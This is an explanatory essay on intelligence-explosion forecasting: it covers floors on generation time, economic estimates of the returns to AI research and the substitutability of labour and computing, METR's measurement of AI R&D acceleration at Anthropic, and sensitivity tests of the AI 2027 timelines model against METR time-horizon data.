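The best-known example of shrinking generation times starts from the regular doubling of computer speed. Suppose AI systems do the research that produces faster computers, and run on those computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Ord credits the idea to Solomonoff, who assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years, and then every two years once the machines matched the human scientific community. Chalmers quotes the series that starts at two years from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky.

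The series reaches infinity only if doublings can eventually take less than a second. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it takes a month, and so does every later one. Growth is then exponential, and there is no singularity.

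The length of the floor makes an enormous difference:

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | infinite | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 262,000 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times |

All three floors remove the singularity. With a floor of one month, a forecaster who expected an explosion is wrong mainly in predicting infinite growth, and is off by about a year on the date. With a floor of one year, the machines are only 16 times as fast after five years, which is quite different from the forecast. Showing that some floor must exist therefore does little to refute the forecast without an estimate of the floor's size.

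A floor on the doubling time has less effect on Solomonoff's more modest forecast, that a community with a budget of ten million dollars a year grows a hundredfold in 11 years. By the time c reaches 100 in his equations, the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two weeks. It is hard to imagine chip makers keeping up with that. If this amount could never double in less than a year, the community would take about 14 years to grow a hundredfold. If machine scientists didn't speed up chip progress at all, and the doubling time stayed at four years, it would take about 30. His model reaches infinity only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, but hundredfold growth mostly requires that computing keep getting cheaper. Solomonoff knew that this was the critical assumption, and wrote that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, we have only a faith based on past performance.

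Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely, and expects it to divide an intelligence explosion into phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times can't fall further, growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally A approaches some ceiling and levels off. This assumes that each pass improves A by a constant percentage. If each pass adds only a constant amount, growth in the third phase is linear.

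Growth could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. As Ord points out, the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm. The first AI systems in the loop may also have weaknesses that they never overcome. Chalmers's point about physical limits is therefore only partly reassuring to a forecaster, because it suggests that one limit is very high, while growth stops at the lowest limit.

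### Telling whether a brake is near

When growth is fast, the data show almost no sign of a damping term until shortly before it takes over. If A grows at the rate A² − εA³, the local growth exponent is 2 when A is tiny compared with the ceiling, 1.99 at a hundredth of the ceiling, 1.89 at a tenth, and 1 at half. With rough data, nobody would notice the change before A reached about a tenth of the ceiling. In the example with a ceiling of a million, A then goes from a tenth of the ceiling to half in less than an hour.

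It works better to look at the parts of the loop. Suppose that designing and training a new model takes twelve months, eleven of research and one of training, and that AI speeds up only the research. Each time the research speed doubles, the loop gets shorter, from 12 months to 6.5, then 3.75, then about 2.4. The first step looks almost like Solomonoff's series. But by the third doubling, training has grown from 8 percent of the loop to 42 percent, and the loop can never take less than a month. An assessor with a record of how the first twelve months were divided between research and training could have worked out that minimum before any speed-up began.

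Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Doubling times are no substitute, because they can shrink even when generation times don't. Suppose every pass takes a year, but the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4 and the third by 16. The doubling time falls from a year to six months and then to three months, but no singularity can follow because the passes aren't getting any shorter.

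Experiments, like training time, could be the term that stops the growth, because AI researchers may think of ideas faster than their computers can test them. If so, there would be long queues for computers, and adding researchers would hardly speed up the work. Economists have tried to measure how much a shortage of computing holds research back.

Chip making has by far the longest loop. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, while redesigning the software around a finished model can take seconds. Chip making limits an explosion only to the extent that progress needs new chips, so an assessor should check how much recent progress came from better software on the same hardware. The very fast loops probably run out of improvements quickly, because they leave most of the system unchanged.

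A lack of training data could stop progress in some fields but not others. Much recent AI progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Performance may level off on tasks where a person has to judge the answer. A forecaster who measures only the first kind of task would miss this, so the two kinds are worth comparing.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds the growing resources needed for validation, which means confirming that a new system is better. As systems improve, tests that once separated good from bad become too easy, and harder ones may take longer to run. A sign of this would be tests taking up a growing share of each generation's time and money. The survey also notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next generation.

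A slow step that limits growth may not do so for long, since the machines can work on speeding it up too. Ord discusses a proposal in which AI systems make training faster with each generation, though he expects this to reach a limit as well. The gains before that limit could still be large. In the series of doublings, cutting the minimum doubling time from a month to half a month raises the speed after five years from about 262,000 times the starting speed to more than two billion times.

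## Estimating the returns to AI research from data

In the simple growth model, progress becomes explosive if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Economists can't observe r directly, so they infer it from records of how much effort people put into a field and how much the field improved.

### Comparing progress with effort

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared several ways of making this inference. The simplest follows from Jones's equation. Technology can grow by a steady percentage only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which requires

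λ × (growth rate of effort) = β × (growth rate of technology)

So r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times technology doubles each time effort doubles. In the United States from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives an r of about 0.27.

This shortcut can be badly wrong, as it is for the chess program Stockfish. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day, and technology by how little computing a version needs to play at a given strength. This efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and effort by 23 percent, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 2.4, far above the threshold. Fitting the whole equation to 255 data points gives an r of 0.825, which is below the threshold.

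Dividing by the growth rate of effort fails here because Stockfish would have kept improving even if the number of tests had stayed constant. The growth rate of effort would then have been zero, making r infinite. Using this shortcut means attributing all progress to growth in effort, when some of it comes from effort that people were already making.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for the pace of improvement. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject. One figure cannot determine both λ and β, so they started with a very broad range of possible values, with r as likely to be above 1 as below it, and calculated how far the figure narrowed that range. The intervals below have a 90 percent probability of containing r if the model is right. The chess interval comes from the standard error of the estimate.

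| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | yes |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | yes |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | no |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | yes |

Only the interval for SAT solvers, programs for logic puzzles like the dinner problem, lies entirely above 1. But Erdil and colleagues inferred the figure behind it rather indirectly. They took a statement that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware, combined it with the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency, and concluded that SAT software also doubled in efficiency every two years. Chess has the best data, and its central estimate is below 1.

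Who is counted can also move r across the threshold. Suppose the software in some field doubles in efficiency every year. If you count only the specialists, whose number doubles every eight months, r is 0.67. If you also count everyone in neighbouring fields, and the combined group doubles every two years, r is 2. This problem is especially likely in new fields, where a small group of specialists can grow much faster than the wider profession.

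A count of people also leaves out the computers they use for experiments. If that computing power grew at the same time and contributed to progress, the estimate of r for labour alone is too high because it includes the computers' contribution.

A more basic weakness of the American productivity data is that productivity and research effort both rose smoothly for decades. Their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data carry about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. They don't believe this, but the view that more researchers bring more progress has to rest on something other than these data. They could rule out a λ of zero for chess, though the effect might partly run the other way, since volunteers may do more testing when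 the program is improving quickly.

### Later estimates and wider feedback loops

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) applied this approach to a singularity forecast. They assumed that AI had taken over all AI research and asked whether better software alone could then keep progress accelerating. They estimated r by comparing how quickly software improved in several fields with how quickly research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their range as 1 to 4.

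Tadepalli's list includes other estimates from 2025. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from data on computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Their range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

Most of these central estimates are a little above the threshold, which favours an explosion, but they are not independent. Three of the estimates mentioned so far are for computer vision, and Ho also worked on the 2024 paper. If counting researchers but not their computers inflates r, it could inflate several of these estimates at once.

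The threshold also depends on what the feedback loop includes. Erdil and colleagues consider an economy that reinvests some of its output in machines, which also provide the research effort. Growth is explosive if r + α exceeds 1, where α measures how strongly output depends on machines. If α is about a third, a common value for today's economies, and r is 0.25, as their fit to the American data suggests, the sum is 0.58 and growth is not explosive. If machines could do all the work, α would be 1, and growth would be explosive for any r above zero.

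Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) take this wider view in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* As Tadepalli describes their model, AI is one sector in an economy-wide loop in which advances in one sector spill over into others. So an r below 1 for software would not rule out an explosion that also ran through chip making and the rest of the economy, although it would probably be slower because factories take time to build. The paper also examines how much the speed at which AI takes over tasks matters.

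### How far AI labour can replace computing power

A shortage of computers for experiments would hold back AI researchers less if they could get by with fewer, better-chosen experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a firm that minimizes its costs will increase its computing per researcher by σ percent.

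The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour increases and computing stays fixed. It uses the standard formula for a constant σ and gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 7 times | 273 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
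| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of computers is fixed. In terms of λ and β, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. This is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1.
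- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must exceed β, where γ is the weight of computing in research. If γ is a half, r has to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get *easier* to find as technology improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because if it were true, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI. The middle condition is also demanding, since only the estimate for SAT solvers is higher than 2 among the central estimates above.

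The threshold at σ = 1 matters less over a limited range than these conditions suggest. At σ = 0.89, extra labour eventually stops helping, but only after it has raised research effort about 273-fold. At σ = 0.5, it stops helping once effort has doubled. To rule out a large burst of progress, and not just an infinite one, a critic who says that a lack of computing power will prevent an explosion has to argue that σ is well below 1.

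To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Three of the firms were founded during that period or have incomplete records, so they had just 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They found that computing per employee rose steeply as computing became cheaper relative to wages, which gives a σ of 2.58 and suggests that labour and computing can easily replace each other.

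But frontier models also became much larger, so testing an idea at close to full scale took more and more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run rather than raw computing power. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

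So the same 27 observations give an estimate of σ that is either well above the threshold or close to zero, depending on how one describes an experiment. We can't tell from the data which description is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the firms used for research. They assumed it was always one third of what the firms used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

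The first estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from 2.58.

### Efficiency and capability

So far, this section has used r as if AI researchers were interchangeable units. Tadepalli objects that, if they were, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing produces on those tasks.

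An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely fast at some tasks, but the tasks people still have to do limit the pace of research. Tadepalli calculates that if AI can do half of all tasks, even unlimited computing makes research at most about 6 times as productive as people alone would be, and if it can do 90 percent, about 370 times. These figures use a σ of 0.61, which here measures how easily one research *task* can replace another.

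If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can take on more tasks, but a fixed number of computers has to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Efficiency gains work like population growth among AI researchers, because the same computers can run more of them. Without those gains, a fixed population faces ever harder problems and progress slows.

Each part has its own returns ratio, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

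The calculation for capability is less direct. It starts from the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI systems succeed at half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

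Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability ratio did in 37 percent, only the efficiency ratio in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and on a model that may be wrong.

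An especially important omission is the computers that run experiments. The model includes only the computers that run the AI researchers themselves, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied cannot occur in it. But progress could also be faster than the model predicts, because it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than the best people at choosing what to work on, except as an efficiency gain.

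The efficiency ratio is also calculated by dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut that overstated r almost threefold for Stockfish. The shortcut made little difference for computer vision, where Erdil and colleagues got 1.45 by division and 1.44 from their fuller method. But the efficiency ratio is estimated at only 1.07, so if that is an overstatement of 7 percent, the true value is at the threshold.

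This is evidence that AI progress is close to the dividing line, a premise the small-factor objection lacked, but it doesn't show that the deciding factor is small. Outcomes differ greatly across Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for the efficiency ratio r, which runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple growth equation with λ = 0.6 and the earlier pace of k = 0.5, an r of 2.52 leads to a singularity in about five and a half years, and an r of 1.07 leads to one in about fifty years. With an r of 0.45, there is no singularity, and AI is only about eight times as capable after ten years.

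Knowing how quickly efficiency improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. No explosions occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of draws in the fastest fifth. AI companies could measure this rate, but published estimates of it currently differ by a factor of ten.

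### METR's measurement at Anthropic

All these estimates describe research that people did, mostly before AI could help much. The closest look so far at a company where AI does a substantial part of the research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

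METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

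When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR says the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

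Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis would bear most directly on σ. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

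Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

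In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing therefore gives outsiders the company's prediction but no new measurement of the speed-up.

In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's staff divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They used Anthropic's own models to produce the ratings, and the company has not published the list of tasks.

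### From a speed-up to a returns ratio

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which brings Cotra's estimate of the required increase to about tenfold.

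Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about twelve, which agrees quite well with Cotra's figure. But her figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If researchers also duplicate one another's work, with λ at 0.6, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 21 times the labour instead of about 6, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

The 26 percent is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do only 26 percent of the tasks, it could make research labour at most 2.2 times as productive, however fast it was. A tenfold uplift would require it to do at least 59 percent. Both numbers may still be right, because the share of work that AI led had been rising quickly before August, and AI can also greatly speed up work that a person leads. Anyone who uses the 26 percent to forecast needs to know that it leaves out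 this second kind of work.

The speed-up provides some evidence about σ. In the table above, with σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort, which barely reaches the low end of Cotra's range of two to three times. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, values of σ much below 0.5 look doubtful. The argument would be stronger if outsiders knew how much compute Anthropic used for experiments, since METR's conclusion about compute concerned training.

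We can infer much less about r from the speed-up, because r also depends on β. In Jones's equation, a sudden increase in research labour immediately raises the growth rate by a factor that depends only on λ. With λ at 0.6, multiplying labour by about 3.2 doubles the pace of progress. This immediate doubling is the same whether β is 0.5, which leads to an explosion, or 0.7, which does not.

The difference between the two cases appears only later. Suppose AI now does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Each time its efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by about 7 percent in the first case and falls by about 7 percent in the second. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to reveal a change that small. After five doublings, the growth rate is 1.4 times its starting value in the first case and 0.7 times in the second, a difference an assessor might be able to detect.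 Five doublings take nearly four years if efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, or a little under two years if the doublings come twice as fast.

The comparison is even harder with real companies, because their computers and staff don't stay fixed. If Anthropic buys more computers and hires more people, its progress can stay fast even when r is below 1. Growth in the share of research that AI does can have the same effect for a while, but that growth ends once AI does all the research. An assessor who sees progress accelerate while these inputs are growing could overestimate r. Even a good measurement would apply only to the levels of technology that AI had already passed through, so it could not establish what r will be in the long run.

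Experiments might give an answer sooner. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. A company could, for example, give some research teams more computing power and others more AI assistance, and compare what they produce. To learn about β, it could give the same AI system the same budget to improve an older training program and a current one. If the system improves the current program much less, ideas have become harder to find, and the size of the drop indicates how quickly.

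## Testing a forecast against other curves and other measures

A forecaster who wants a date doesn't need the returns ratio. It is enough to measure what AI systems can do, extend the trend, and read off when it reaches some target. The date then looks as if it came from the data, but it may owe more to the type of curve the forecaster chose. To find out, redo the forecast several times with one change each time:

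1. Fit another functional form to the same measurements.
2. Move each input across its plausible range.
3. Leave out the latest measurements, and then the earliest.
4. Measure progress in a different way.

A reader can test a forecast by trying other curves and other measures and recording how far the date moves each time. If it moves most when the reader changes something that nobody has measured, the date comes mainly from an assumption. The AI 2027 forecast is good for practising this test because the forecasters published their code, an outside critic analysed the forecast closely, and the forecasters replied in detail.

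### METR's time horizon

AI 2027 extends the time horizon, the measure that Tadepalli used for capability. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR paid people to attempt software tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results. One way to write that curve is

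chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, h was 50 minutes. It succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, so the curve implies 20 percent on tasks of about 2 hours 47 minutes. These are all human times. The model itself may have needed much less.

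GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. METR found that models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since then. Counting only models from 2024 onwards, they had doubled about every three and a half months, but that estimate is based on few models.

### From a time horizon to a date

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the first big milestone, a superhuman coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

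Their simpler method starts from the 15-minute horizon at 80 percent success and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a target horizon of 1.5 months of human work would be enough, while Lifland wanted ten years because real projects give less feedback than METR's tasks and top experts would have finished those tasks sooner than METR's testers did. The target is a common weak point, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "extrapolating trends with no clear finish line" as one of the mistakes.

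The forecasters also had to choose a curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability that every doubling takes the same time, 45 percent that each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and 10 percent that each takes 10 percent longer. Jurkovic's probabilities were similar.

The table gives the months from March 2025 until the horizon reaches the target. It uses Lifland's target of ten years except where it lists another, and it leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up research. The ranges for the target and the doubling time are Lifland's.

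| What changes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 37 |
| Starting horizon of 7.5 minutes | 78 | 38 |
| Target of 1 month | 42 | 28 |
| Target of 1,200 years | 104 | 41 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 41 | 21 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 147 | 74 |

The faster curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, brings the date forward by three years. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last, the wait is 14 years. The doubling time matters about as much as the curve, and it depends on which models you count. With equal doublings, the wait is 114 months on the seven-month trend and 57 months on the trend since 2024, so Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time of 4.5 months was a compromise between the two trends.

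The changes also interact. Raising the target from a month to 1,200 years adds more than five years on the slower curve but 13 months on the faster one. An assessor who tested the target only on the faster curve would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

### How far the shape fixes the date

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique of the model. The most important criticism concerned the faster curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings take

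T + Td + Td² + … = T / (1 − d)

With T at 4.5 and d at 0.9, this is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in the formula. If the curve started from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would still reach a ten-year horizon in month 45, only eight months later. If every doubling took the same time, the same change would add more than 13 years.

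*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues against lowering the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. It holds that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI should start further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. If you extend the curve backwards from 15 minutes, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach the target.

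This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't remove the problem. If METR had measured the horizon wrongly and it was really 7.5 minutes, with the doubling time still 4.5 months, the curve's date would move by less than a month. The date therefore depends almost entirely on T and d. METR's data provide some evidence about T, but the forecasters chose d by judgement. If d is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the time to infinity doubles from 45 months to 90.

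METR's data don't determine d either. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months at that date. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend by arguing that certain data points should be excluded. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never. The forecasters said they liked and agreed with this part of the critique.

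### The case for an infinite horizon

The data don't settle the curve's shape, so the forecast relies on two other arguments. The main one is that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of progress is enough to build such a system, the horizon has to reach infinity after that much progress, which an exponential curve can't do.

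The argument depends on what counts as success. METR measures whether an AI completes a task, not whether it does better than a person. If a superintelligence still failed more often as tasks got longer, its horizon at 80 percent success might be very long but finite. Lifland and Jurkovic noted this in their original write-up.

Lifland later tried to address the difficulty with a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times as fast. They could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 1.6 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.984^100, or about 80 percent. But the coders must also recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program passes its tests and much harder when the task is to choose a research direction.

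The other argument is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend on many separate pieces of knowledge. Increasing task length from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less progress than increasing it from one minute to two. This is plausible, though nobody has measured it at such lengths.

A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog called curves of this kind "unphysical", but an infinite time horizon need not involve any infinite physical quantity. A better objection is that we can infer little about a curve's current shape from the fact that it ends at infinity. Lifland concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though he doesn't expect it to. He also estimated the difficulty of doublings at different horizon lengths without looking at what his answers implied for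 the curve. His estimates implied that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons. He guessed that the real speed-up would begin at horizons of weeks to months, well beyond anything METR had measured when he built the model.

### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model into the past, which is another cheap test of a forecast. On top of either curve, the model assumes that AI speeds up research. It sets this speed-up at about 1.1 in early 2025, and Lifland's estimate for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 8.5. Run backwards to 2022, the formula gives about 0.6. That makes no sense, because 1 means no help from AI, and nobody thinks AI was making research slower.

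The forecasters found that a bug had caused this. The code used a speed-up of 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder, when it should have used 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed Lifland's median date by nine months. It also made the faster-than-exponential curve fit past horizons much better, but the forecasters called this largely luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing.

Lifland had already recorded the effect of each change he made in May 2025. Allowing properly for diminishing returns to research added 13 months to the median forecast for a superhuman coder, and no other change to the simpler method moved it by more than five. Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30. The correction was large, but a 30 percent chance would still have deserved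 attention.

The forecasters' other method, which Lifland preferred, shows why it matters which values someone tries when varying an input. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which Lifland and Jurkovic expected the best human to score about 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores, assumed that it would level off at about 2, and reported that changing this ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5. As titotal pointed out, AI would never reach the target with a ceiling of 1.4. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen partly based on the fitted curve, rather than the curve itself. The forecasters agreed that fitting the curve had little point, and dropped it.

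They published a new model on 31 December 2025. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software, and it sets d at 0.92 in the median case. A reader who tried the model told titotal that d was still crucial. The forecasters now think they should have given the faster-than-exponential curve more than 45 percent, although the new model's dates are later overall. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, describe the shift in their median dates as gradual.

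### What METR has measured since

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR had measured its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. A commenter took the second figure as strong evidence against AI 2027, whose published graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The forecasters had drawn that graph separately from their model, and a bug made it rise too fast in 2025. With median inputs, the model's faster curve gives about 33 minutes for August and a little over an hour for December.

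In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

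The next table compares these measurements with three curves that start at 50 minutes in March 2025. It again leaves out the model's extra speed-up from AI research.

| Date | METR's 50% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.5 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
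| November 2026 | about 40 hours | 6 hours | 44 hours | 40 hours |
| December 2028 | – | 72 hours | 6,200 hours | infinite |

The seven-month trend was much too slow. AI 2027's faster curve and a plain exponential drawn from the models of 2024 and early 2025 both come very close to the latest measurement. But two years after that measurement, the exponential reaches about three years of human work, while AI 2027's curve reaches infinity.

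To tell the curves apart, you would have to check whether the doublings are getting shorter. On the faster curve, a doubling should have taken about 2.5 months by November 2026. METR's 3.6 months is longer, but it is an average over a period, and the faster curve's average since March 2025 is also 3.6 months. A rise from 12 hours to 40 in nine months means a doubling about every five months, which would suggest a slowdown. But the 95 percent interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, doublings took about three months.

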